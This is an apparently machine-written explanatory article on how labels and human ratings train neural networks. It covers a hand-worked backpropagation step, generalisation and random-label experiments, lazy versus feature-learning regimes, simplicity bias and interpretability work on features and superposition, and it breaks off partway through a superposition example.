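# How labelled examples and human ratings train a deep-learning model

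## How a network learns from labelled examples

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or the next word. Its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. The procedure runs the network on data, measures how far the output is from the wanted output, changes the weights slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. People supply information about the wanted output mainly through labels, which mark one output as correct for a given example, and ratings, which record how good an output is or which of several outputs is better. Makers of image classifiers mostly use labels alone, while makers of chatbots use both.

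Developers train a modern language model in stages, and use labels and ratings at different ones. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of existing text, so the text itself supplies the labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores usually come from a second network trained on human ratings, in which people compare answers, but an automatic check such as a unit test can also provide them. The order of the stages varies. For the largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more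 carefully. The team next ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the results into one model, and finished with a last round of supervised fine-tuning. Developers who care mainly about tasks with checkable answers often skip training on people's preferences, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use the same method of learning from labels, which is older than language models and can be shown with a network small enough to calculate by hand.

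### One training step by hand

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum before passing it on. A common non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each number a hidden layer computes is the activity of a hidden unit.

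A simple example network has one input, one hidden unit and three outputs, which stand for cat, dog and fox. The weight from the input to the hidden unit is w = 0.5, and the weights from the hidden unit to the cat, dog and fox outputs are 2, 1 and 0. In this example, the input is x = 2.

The calculation from input to output is called the forward pass. The hidden unit computes h = ReLU(0.5 × 2) = 1. Multiplying h by the output weights gives scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. A function called softmax converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Here e² = 7.389, e¹ = 2.718 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox.

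The label for this example is dog. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the label. The standard choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. Here that is −ln 0.245 = 1.408. The loss would be 0 if the network had given dog a probability of 1, and 4.6 if it had given dog 0.01. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

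The logarithm in the loss comes from maximum likelihood, an old statistical method. Hanada's lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), explain the method with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If the chance of heads is p, the probability of that outcome is 1140 × p¹⁷ × (1 − p)³, which is largest at p = 0.85, so 0.85 is the estimate. Hanada acknowledges that nothing proves this is the best criterion, and says people use it because it seems natural to them. Minimising the sum of the minus-logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to maximising the product of the probabilities. Cross-entropy therefore pushes the network's output towards the frequencies of the labels, including minority labels. If 20 identical photographs are labelled dog 17 times and cat 3 times, the loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.85 for dog and 0.15 for cat.

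To lower the loss, the training procedure needs the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input. It first computes the effect of each score on the loss, which with softmax and cross-entropy is the probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for dog and 0 for the others. The resulting error signals are 0.665 for cat, −0.755 for dog and 0.090 for fox, so a slightly higher cat score would raise the loss and a slightly higher dog score would lower it.

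From there the procedure works backwards through both layers:

- An output weight affects its score in proportion to h. Since h = 1, the gradients of the three output weights are just the error signal: 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090.
- The hidden unit affects all three scores, each through its own weight, so the gradient at h is 2 × 0.665 + 1 × (−0.755) + 0 × 0.090 = 0.575.
- The hidden weight affects h in proportion to the input, and ReLU passes the change through unaltered because its input is positive. So the gradient at w is 0.575 × 2 = 1.15.

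Finally, the training algorithm updates each weight by moving it against its gradient. A setting called the learning rate controls how far the weight moves. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is the old weight minus 0.1 times the gradient.

| | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weight w | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.385 |
| Output weight, cat | 2 | 0.665 | 1.933 |
| Output weight, dog | 1 | −0.755 | 1.076 |
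| Output weight, fox | 0 | 0.090 | −0.009 |
| Hidden unit h | 1 | 0.575 | 0.770 |
| Probability of dog | 0.245 | | 0.297 |
| Loss | 1.408 | | 1.215 |

The network still favours cat, but less so, and the loss on this example has dropped from 1.408 to about 1.215.

The label concerned only the output, and nobody specified what the hidden unit should compute. But training lowered the unit's response to this input from 1 to 0.77, because a high value of h favours cat (weight 2) more than dog (weight 1). If only the output weights had changed, the loss would have fallen to about 1.307, so roughly half of the improvement came from the hidden layer. A feature is a property of the input that a network computes internally and uses for its output. Labels shape features indirectly, through the gradient that reaches the hidden layers.

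In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote that the ability to create useful new features distinguished backpropagation from earlier methods. (David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently discovered variants of backpropagation.) One of their demonstrations used two family trees with identical structures, one of 12 English people and one of 12 Italians. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to output the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't indicate that Colin was English or belonged to the youngest generation. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 possible facts, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining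 facts right. Four facts are a very small test, but the features help explain the success. The network represented an English person and the corresponding Italian in nearly the same way, so what it learned from one tree carried over to the other.

A larger learning rate can stop a network from learning instead of speeding it up. If the cat, dog and fox network uses a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the hidden weight falls to −0.65, ReLU turns the hidden unit's value into 0, all three scores become 0, and each animal gets a probability of one third. The loss is now 1.099, which is lower than after the small step. But the gradient is zero for all four weights, because while the hidden unit's value is 0, a small change to any weight leaves the scores at 0. The network is stuck giving each animal a probability of one third on this input and on every other positive one.

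Real training runs take several precautions against bad steps. The K2 Team raised the learning rate of its largest model gradually over the first 4,500 steps, up to a peak of 0.00014, and capped the overall size of the gradient. (The 0.00014 isn't directly comparable to the 0.1 above, since the team used AdamW, a variant of the update that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients.)

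### Mini-batches and held-out data

A step that improves the output for one photograph can make it worse for another. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore added up the gradients over all their examples before changing any weight, which works for 100 facts but is impractical for trillions of tokens. The usual compromise, stochastic gradient descent, is to average the gradient over a mini-batch, a small random part of the data, then update the weights and repeat with a new mini-batch. A mini-batch is small only relative to the whole dataset. In pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model, each one held about 34 million tokens, and the run took 450,000 steps.

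Developers reduce a network's loss on the training data so that it will give good outputs on new inputs, which is called generalisation. A network could, in principle, store the answer to every training example and be useless on anything else. Hanada explains that developers therefore split their data into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set, which they use only to measure performance. If they also try several designs and pick the best, they need a separate validation set for the choice. Otherwise they would be fitting their choice to the test set, and the test result would no longer show how the chosen network does on new data.

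Training loss alone can overstate the benefit of a change several times over, even in routine decisions. Before setting the mini-batch size, the K2 Team trained small models of three widths, using both the planned batch size and one about half as large. The smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. On held-out validation data, the gains shrank to 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the models, and the model with the largest training gain did 0.1% worse.

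*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives exact terms for these ideas from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when this kind of learning works. The empirical error of a classifier is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn new example wrong. The error rate on the test set is an estimate of this probability. The generalisation gap is the difference between the empirical error and the true risk. These definitions assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, with the same frequencies. This assumption often fails in the real world, but generalisation is puzzling even when it holds.

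### Labels that mean nothing

Classical theory guarantees a small generalisation gap if the learner chooses from a class of functions with low enough capacity, meaning the ability of its functions to fit arbitrary labels. A class that can fit any labels will also fit noise, so a good fit is no evidence that the learner has found a real pattern. Deep networks often have far more weights than training examples, which suggests a huge capacity, yet they generalise well in practice. One could hope this is because stochastic gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the network could express.

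Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label in two standard image datasets with a random one, then trained the usual networks with unchanged settings. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The results below are for two versions of a network called Inception, trained without any of the extra techniques meant to prevent memorisation.

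| Dataset and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on the test set, because there was no pattern to learn. Surprisingly, they still fitted all 50,000 training labels perfectly, and took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. They also fitted the training set perfectly when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So they learned whatever pattern was left while memorising the rest.

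Techniques against memorisation include weight decay (which keeps weights small), dropout (which switches off random units during training) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the images). Together they raised test accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 77.84%. But networks trained without them still generalised far better than chance, and in most cases networks could fit random labels even when these techniques were used, although one smaller network with weight decay failed to. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such techniques help but are unlikely to be the fundamental reason why networks generalise.

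They also proved that the capacity to memorise is cheap. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples that consist of d numbers each. Their CIFAR-10 images had 2,352 numbers after cropping, so about 102,000 weights would be enough for all 50,000 images, and their Inception network had about 1.65 million. (The theorem only says that suitable weights exist. That gradient descent actually finds weights which fit random labels is the experimental result.)

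Perfect accuracy on the training set is no evidence that the labels are right, or even that they are related to the inputs. Networks can learn wrong labels as well as correct ones, and people who label data make mistakes.

Networks trained on true labels do more than memorise, since a network that only memorised couldn't classify 85.75% of unseen images correctly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, the finding that networks can also fit random labels undermines guarantees based only on a network's architecture, which are usually too weak to be informative. Even training on random labels can involve more than memorisation. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks were trained first on random labels and then on fresh images from the same dataset. The first round sometimes helped with the second,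 so the networks had evidently learned something about the images. In other cases it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

Researchers still disagree about why networks generalise when trained on true labels, given that they could fit any labels, and about whether this is a mystery at all. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks there is little mystery. On his account, a learner can choose from an extremely flexible class of functions and still generalise, as long as it has a soft preference for simple ones. For example, a polynomial with 150 terms can fit pure noise, but if training penalises the higher-order terms more heavily, it will fit a straight line to points that lie on a line. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical model, can likewise fit noisy labels perfectly and still generalise reasonably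 well.

He supports this with a theorem that doesn't depend on the capacity of the class. Assign a prior weight P(h) to every possible function h before seeing the data, with more weight on functions that have a short description. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A rough calculation shows how this separates true labels from random ones. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a function that reproduces them can't have a shorter description than that. With n = 50,000, the square root is then more than 1, so the theorem correctly guarantees nothing. True labels have a pattern, and a network that captures it could have a far shorter description. But to guarantee that the true risk is at most ten percentage points above the training error, the trained network would have to compress to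 only about 1,400 bits. This limit rises with more data, and Wilson cites informative guarantees of this type for models with billions of weights.

Sterkenburg and colleagues find appeals to simplicity unsatisfying. The classical theorems are about classes of functions, they argue, whereas the newer explanations are about individual functions, and how simple an individual function is depends on the language used to describe it. They know of no theorem that connects the proposed kinds of simplicity to good generalisation. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar rule of method.

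One of these proposals is that gradient descent generalises because it tends to find solutions with small weights. This tendency exists for certain linear models, but a result from Zhang and colleagues does not fit this explanation well. When they changed how they prepared the images in a dataset of handwritten digits, the test error halved from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of the weights, a measure of their size, rose from about 220 to 390.

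Wilson's inequality, a theorem about individual functions, does not answer the objection, because it holds for any prior weights fixed in advance, sensible or not, and is informative only if training ends at a function those weights favour. Researchers still have to explain why gradient descent on photographs or text ends at such functions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect an explanation eventually, and point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. They concede that no unified theory yet explains why or how trained networks perform so well. Developers therefore still rely mainly on held-out data to find out whether a particular network has generalised.

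### Text that supplies its own labels

Pretraining a language model avoids the work of labelling that images require, because the next token of a text can serve as the label for everything before it. The sentence "The cat sat on the mat" provides the input "The cat sat on the" with the label "mat", the input "The cat sat on" with the label "the", and so on for every position. The training step is the same as in the worked example, but with more outputs. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so the last layer computes 250,624 scores instead of three. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, and backpropagation computes the gradients used to update the weights. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.4 per token.

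Formal treatments, such as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), usually state the objective as maximising the sum of ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in a text, where xₜ is the token at position t. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy loss.

Nobody has to label the text for next-token prediction, but the labels still come largely from the people who wrote it. This is less true than it was a few years ago, and about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic. Many continuations occur after "My favourite colour is", and as with the coin, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each one occurs in texts like the training data. If a third of writers make a particular mistake after a particular phrase, the best prediction gives that mistake a probability of one third. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching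 what people write, whether or not it is true or useful. A pretrained model may well continue a question with more questions, since questions often come in lists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the result of pretraining as a base model that is generally not yet suited to practical applications.

Supervised fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights, using prompts with example answers, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" with the answer "Canberra". The loss is the same as before, except that it normally counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model isn't trained to produce the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, describes this stage as imitation of ideal responses that people have written. People were originally meant to write all the responses, but they can't have done so at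 today's scale. The last round for the largest K2-Horizon model ran over 330 billion tokens, and the K2 Team has published software pipelines that regenerate its post-training data.

A network trained by imitation may not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. This weakness has been familiar since the late 1980s, when a network called ALVINN learned to steer a van from recordings of a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the road, so the recordings contained no examples of how to get back to it. A language model faces a similar problem. In supervised fine-tuning, it predicts each token of an example answer from the correct tokens before it. In use, it continues its own earlier tokens, which may include a mistake that no example shows how to correct. One remedy from robotics is to let the trained system act, ask the expert for the right action in the situations it gets into,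 and train on those as well.

A further limit is that cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the example's own tokens, so a good answer in different words counts for no more than a false one. Suppose the example answer is "Canberra", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.3. The loss is 1.2 whether the remaining probability is on "The" (as the start of "The capital is Canberra") or on "Sydney". With enough varied examples, this matters less for questions of fact. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that for qualities such as politeness, safety, tone or creativity, it is hard to specify a single correct response, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

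## How features form during training, and which come first

A network has features even before training, because its random initial weights turn every input into a set of numbers. Training can lower the loss by changing how much the output relies on each feature, or by changing the features themselves. In the cat, dog and fox example, it did both. Theorists call training lazy if the features hardly change, and rich, or feature-learning, if they change a lot.

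### Lazy and rich training

The scale of the network's output strongly affects which of the two happens. For example, a network might output α × a × w for the input 1, where w is the hidden weight, a is the output weight and α is a fixed multiplier. Both weights start at 1, and training has to raise the output by 1. If α is 100, the product a × w only has to grow from 1 to 1.01, so each weight changes by about 0.5%. If α is 0.1, the product has to grow from 1 to 11, so each weight more than triples.

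Simon and colleagues show the same effect in a larger network, repeating an experiment by Chizat and colleagues. A network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate a fixed network with three hidden units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell but the hidden weights barely moved. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the directions of the fixed network's three units.

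In a wide network, tiny changes in thousands of hidden units can add up to a large change in the output. A standard rule scales the initial weights by 1/√width, and in an infinitely wide network that follows it, the features change only negligibly. If the output is scaled down by 1/width instead, the hidden layers have to change more to compensate, and even an infinitely wide network learns features. Smaller initial weights and larger gradient steps also favour feature learning.

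Lazy training is popular with theorists because they can solve it. If the weights θ stay close to their initial values θ₀, a first-order approximation describes the whole of training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

In the lazy limit, the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only chooses how to weight them. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), measures how much a training step on the input x′ changes the output for x, and therefore how much a label on one photograph affects the output for another. In this limit, the kernel is fixed before the network is trained on any labels. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a related limit, the neural network Gaussian process, in which the internal representations do not depend on the labels.

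Lazy theory can't fully explain how real networks learn. The family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues developed units for nationality and generation, which a lazy network would not have done. Lazy theory also often predicts that networks need more training examples than they do. But it may describe later stages of training quite well. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly lazy. If that holds generally, a model mostly learns new uses during fine-tuning for features it acquired in pretraining.

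### Strong patterns first

The order in which features form is easiest to calculate in a deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear functions between them. Training it is still a non-linear problem because its output depends on the product of the layers' weights.

Suppose such a network learns about a canary, a salmon, a sunflower and an oak, each with its own input unit. Each item has ten labels, with values of +1 or −1. Nine, such as "has a mouth", separate the animals from the plants, and the tenth is "yellow", which is true of the canary and the sunflower. The labels contain two patterns, animal versus plant and yellow versus not yellow. A pattern's strength is a singular value of the correlation between inputs and outputs. Here the strengths are 3 and 1 in suitable units, because strength grows with the square root of the number of labels that share the pattern.

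Let a be the amount of a pattern that a two-layer network has learned, which starts near 0 and ends at the pattern's strength s. Under some simplifying assumptions (uncorrelated inputs, tiny gradient steps and initial weights that line up with the patterns), a grows at the rate

2a(s − a).

The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a appears because backpropagation multiplies each layer's gradient by the other layer's weights. When both layers' weights are near zero, the gradients are tiny, so learning starts slowly. It speeds up as the weights grow, then levels off as the error shrinks. The table shows the result when a starts at 0.001 for both patterns, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

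| | Animal or plant (strength 3) | Yellow or not (strength 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn half the pattern | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| Share learned at time 2.1 | 99% | 6% |

The network takes 2.6 times as long to learn the weaker pattern as the stronger one. The exact time to learn half of a pattern is ln((s − a₀)/a₀) / (2s), where s is the pattern's strength and a₀ is the starting value. As a₀ shrinks, the logarithms for the two patterns become nearly equal, so the time becomes inversely proportional to the strength and the ratio of the two times approaches 3.

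This behaviour, which Saxe and colleagues worked out in 2014, depends on depth. With a single layer, the rate is s − a, and the network learns half of each pattern by time 0.69. According to Simon and colleagues, extra layers, small initial weights, noisier mini-batches and weight decay all strengthen the preference for strong patterns, and non-linear networks also often learn simpler functions before complex ones. Some researchers think this order helps generalisation by separating signal from noise. For example, an isolated labelling mistake is usually a weak pattern, so the network would fit it late.

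Learning features doesn't always help, however. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated that a single gradient step in an infinitely wide deep linear network adds a component aligned with the labels to every layer's features. This component grows with the square of the learning rate and with depth. It is 5 times as strong in the second layer as in the first, and 14 times as strong in the third.

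They then compared predictions from the new features with predictions from the initial ones, using ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty that shrinks predictions towards zero. For the same penalty, the learned features multiply every prediction by the same factor, which is at least 1. This undoes some of the shrinkage but also amplifies noise. Predictions improve overall if the inputs vary strongly along one direction, that direction matters for the label, and there isn't too much noise. With one training example for every five input dimensions and an extremely strong direction, a signal-to-noise ratio above about 0.06 is enough to guarantee an improvement.

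If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or the direction in which they vary most is irrelevant to the label, no learning rate or penalty makes the learned features better than well-tuned fixed ones. This result covers the first training step of a linear network, which can't discover non-linear features later on. Still, it shows that the advantage of feature learning depends on structure in the data, so experiments on unstructured inputs could miss that advantage.

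### Building features layer by layer

Non-linear networks can use combinations of inputs that predict the label even when no single input does. Suppose there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. Neither input is correlated with the label, so a linear method gets nowhere. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a simplified model of how deep networks find features in such cases, called Neural LoFi. It builds one layer at a time:

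1. Multiply each pair of current features together, multiply the result by the label y, and average over the training examples. For a feature vector z, this gives the matrix C = average of y·z·zᵀ. In the example, C has 0 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, because x₁x₂ always equals the label.
2. Find the combinations of features whose squares are most correlated with the label, positively or negatively. These are the eigenvectors of C with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Here they are proportional to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The square of x₁ + x₂ is 4 if the inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. (The full procedure also keeps the direction with the largest ordinary correlation, but in this example there is none.)
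3. Mix the selected features with random weights and apply a non-linear function. This is the lift, which turns a few features into many. For instance, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) add up to 2 if the inputs are equal and 0 if they differ, so the label is now a linear function of the features.
4. Treat the lifted features as the input to the next layer and repeat. After the last layer, fit a linear output.

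The procedure needs no backpropagation. Dandi and colleagues derive it from gradient descent, but only for the early part of training and only for layers trained one after another from vanishingly small initial weights. Under these conditions, each direction grows exponentially at a rate that depends on its eigenvalue, so the features most correlated with the label form first, much as in the linear network.

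They also prove that, among all features of equal complexity relative to the current representation, step 2 picks those whose squares correlate most with the training labels. As the layers become wider, the selected features converge to fixed limits, provided that their eigenvalues are well separated from the rest. It is a hypothesis that ordinary deep networks, whose layers all train at once, learn features in roughly this way.

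The model also predicts how much data a feature requires. In a small sample, many useless features correlate with the label by chance. A real feature becomes learnable once its true correlation exceeds these chance correlations, which shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Weaker features therefore need more data as well as more training time.

Depth can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In one artificial task, the label depended on a quantity that was quadratic in some hidden variables, which were themselves quadratic in the inputs. A method with fixed features must fit a function of at least the fourth degree, and with d inputs it needs on the order of d⁴ examples to beat guessing. Neural LoFi first recovers the hidden variables, which leaves an easier problem, and the version that Dandi and colleagues tested needed on the order of d²·⁵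 examples. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. But the procedure works only if each intermediate step leaves a statistical trace in the label.

The evidence from real images is encouraging but limited. Neural LoFi beat networks with fixed random features at classifying CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles, and its first convolutional filters resembled familiar colour and edge detectors. Its features also became stable at about the sample sizes the theory predicted, though this tests the theory against its own procedure, not against a network trained by gradient descent.

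Dandi and colleagues made that comparison separately, with four-layer networks. When they trained the layers one at a time, each layer's features moved towards the Neural LoFi features during its turn. When they trained all layers together, as developers normally do, this clean sequence disappeared. With enough data and training, ordinary gradient descent also became more accurate than Neural LoFi.

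### Labels that supply the intermediate steps

If intermediate steps are hard to detect from the final label, people can label them too. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) thinks this is an underrated reason for the success of deep learning. A person who recognises a car can't describe the algorithm their brain uses, but can point out wheels, windows and curved lines. Daniely sees such labels as fragments of the algorithm, and providing them as halfway between programming a computer explicitly and showing it only inputs and final answers. He extends the idea to language models, suggesting that people unintentionally supplied a vast number of labels, from very simple to very complex, when they built the internet.

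His main theorem concerns examples with many labels arranged in a hierarchy. The lowest labels are simple functions of the input, and each higher label is a simple function of lower ones. A function is simple here if it is the sign of a low-degree polynomial. Stochastic gradient descent can learn all the labels with data and computation that grow only polynomially, even if the network isn't given the hierarchy.

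The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer learns the lowest labels, and the next several layers make those outputs more decisive, after which the labels one level up are easy to learn. In a residual network like this one, each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, so the outputs for easy labels remain available as features for harder ones.

A second theorem is about where the hierarchy might come from. Daniely models the brain as a circuit with several levels, in which each unit depends on a few units one level down. The final label could be so complex that it probably couldn't feasibly be learned from inputs and answers alone, so the person also provides other labels. Each of these is the majority vote of a random selection of units on one level. With enough of these labels on every level, a learnable hierarchy almost certainly exists.

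This supports the value of detailed labels, but it doesn't show that real datasets work this way. The main theorem requires every example to come with all of its correct labels, whereas a photograph of a dog is usually labelled "dog" and not also "animal". Next-token prediction likewise marks only one token as correct at each position. Daniely acknowledges that whether gradient descent provably succeeds with one label per example is still an open problem. His proof also assumes the network is trained one layer at a time with an unusual loss, and he leaves it to future work to test whether real labels form hierarchies.

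### Simplicity bias

Neural LoFi selects features that are predictive but also simple relative to what the network already computes. Simplicity bias is the general tendency of training to find simple functions, even when more complex ones would fit the data as well or better. This bias can help a network generalise, or make it rely on a shortcut.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the tendency through data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N photographs that they already have. You could first send a model that predicts the labels and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the message is

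bits to describe the model + N × bits per label that the model leaves unexplained.

The best model is the one with the shortest total message. The part of the message that describes the model has a fixed length, but the rest grows with the number of examples, N, so the best choice changes as the dataset grows. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the label can be predicted from a digit's colour, its shape, or a set of small watermarks.

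| Feature | Bits for the model | Bits left per label | Total, 1,000 labels | Total, 10,000 labels | Total, 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 100,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 41,000 |
| Watermarks | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,100 | 11,000 | 30,000 |

Colour is the best feature to learn from up to 3,000 labels, shape from 3,000 to 90,000, and watermarks beyond that. Adding data first favours a better feature over an easier one, but can later make it worthwhile to memorise a complicated cue. If that cue exists only in the training data, a smaller dataset would have produced a more reliable network.

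Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch features at the predicted points. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a colour and a watermark, and they controlled how well these predicted the label. To find out which feature a trained network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable, and switched to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts that they drop one feature entirely and adopt another.

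The test depends on how one measures the length of a model's description. Marty and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. This partly answers the objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues that simplicity depends on the language of description, because the network now provides that language. However, because the theory takes the difficulty of each feature from experiments, it can predict when the network will switch but can't explain why colour is simpler than shape for a network.

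The account also suggests that a feature that would be hard to learn from scratch may be easy to learn in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model has already learned a lot of structure. Marty and colleagues proposed this but didn't test it, though it fits the evidence that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features.

### Predicting the features of large networks

No theory can yet use a large model's architecture and training data to predict which features it will learn. The calculations above cover linear networks, layers trained one at a time, a single gradient step, or datasets with a few planted features. Simon and colleagues say that each solvable non-linear model captures only part of how networks learn, and that no common framework unites these models. Researchers agree that feature learning requires a hidden unit's activity on a given input to change during training, but they don't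 agree on a fuller definition.

Much of the difficulty comes from the data, because every result above depends on which patterns the inputs contain and how strongly they predict the labels, and nobody has a simple mathematical description of photographs or text. Simon and colleagues point to practical successes, such as rules for transferring training settings from small models to large ones. But they expect a theory closer to physics, which would predict averages and overall trends. It would leave the detailed contents of a particular network to mechanistic interpretability, the study of trained networks from the inside, which they compare to biology.

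## What the learned features are and how researchers find them

Researchers began with image classifiers, where it is easy to show what a hidden unit responds to. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus traced the activity of hidden units back to the pixels that had caused it. Early layers responded to edges, corners and patches of colour, middle layers to textures, and later layers to whole objects and parts of them, such as dogs' faces.

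Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied individual hidden units, or neurons, in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Some neurons in an early layer each seemed to detect curves of a particular orientation, although ImageNet has no label for curves. To check this, the researchers generated images that made a neuron as active as possible, and these showed curves. Artificial curves also activated the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activity faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one.

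Later layers combined curves into circles, and wheels and windows into cars. Other features were unexpected. For example, some neurons responded to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

But many neurons had no single meaning. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that activated it most contained whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. Such neurons make a network much harder to understand, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weight between them could represent any of 25 connections.

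### Directions and superposition

A feature can be spread across several neurons. The neurons in a layer produce a list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. Researchers measure a feature along a direction by multiplying the activations by these weights and adding the results. The next layer also computes weighted sums, so it can use a feature spread over hundreds of neurons as easily as a feature in one.

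This freedom lets a network store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in very small networks. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
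- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the layer's activations are the sum of their directions. The table shows the value the next layer gets along each direction, before and after a ReLU.

| Active features | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

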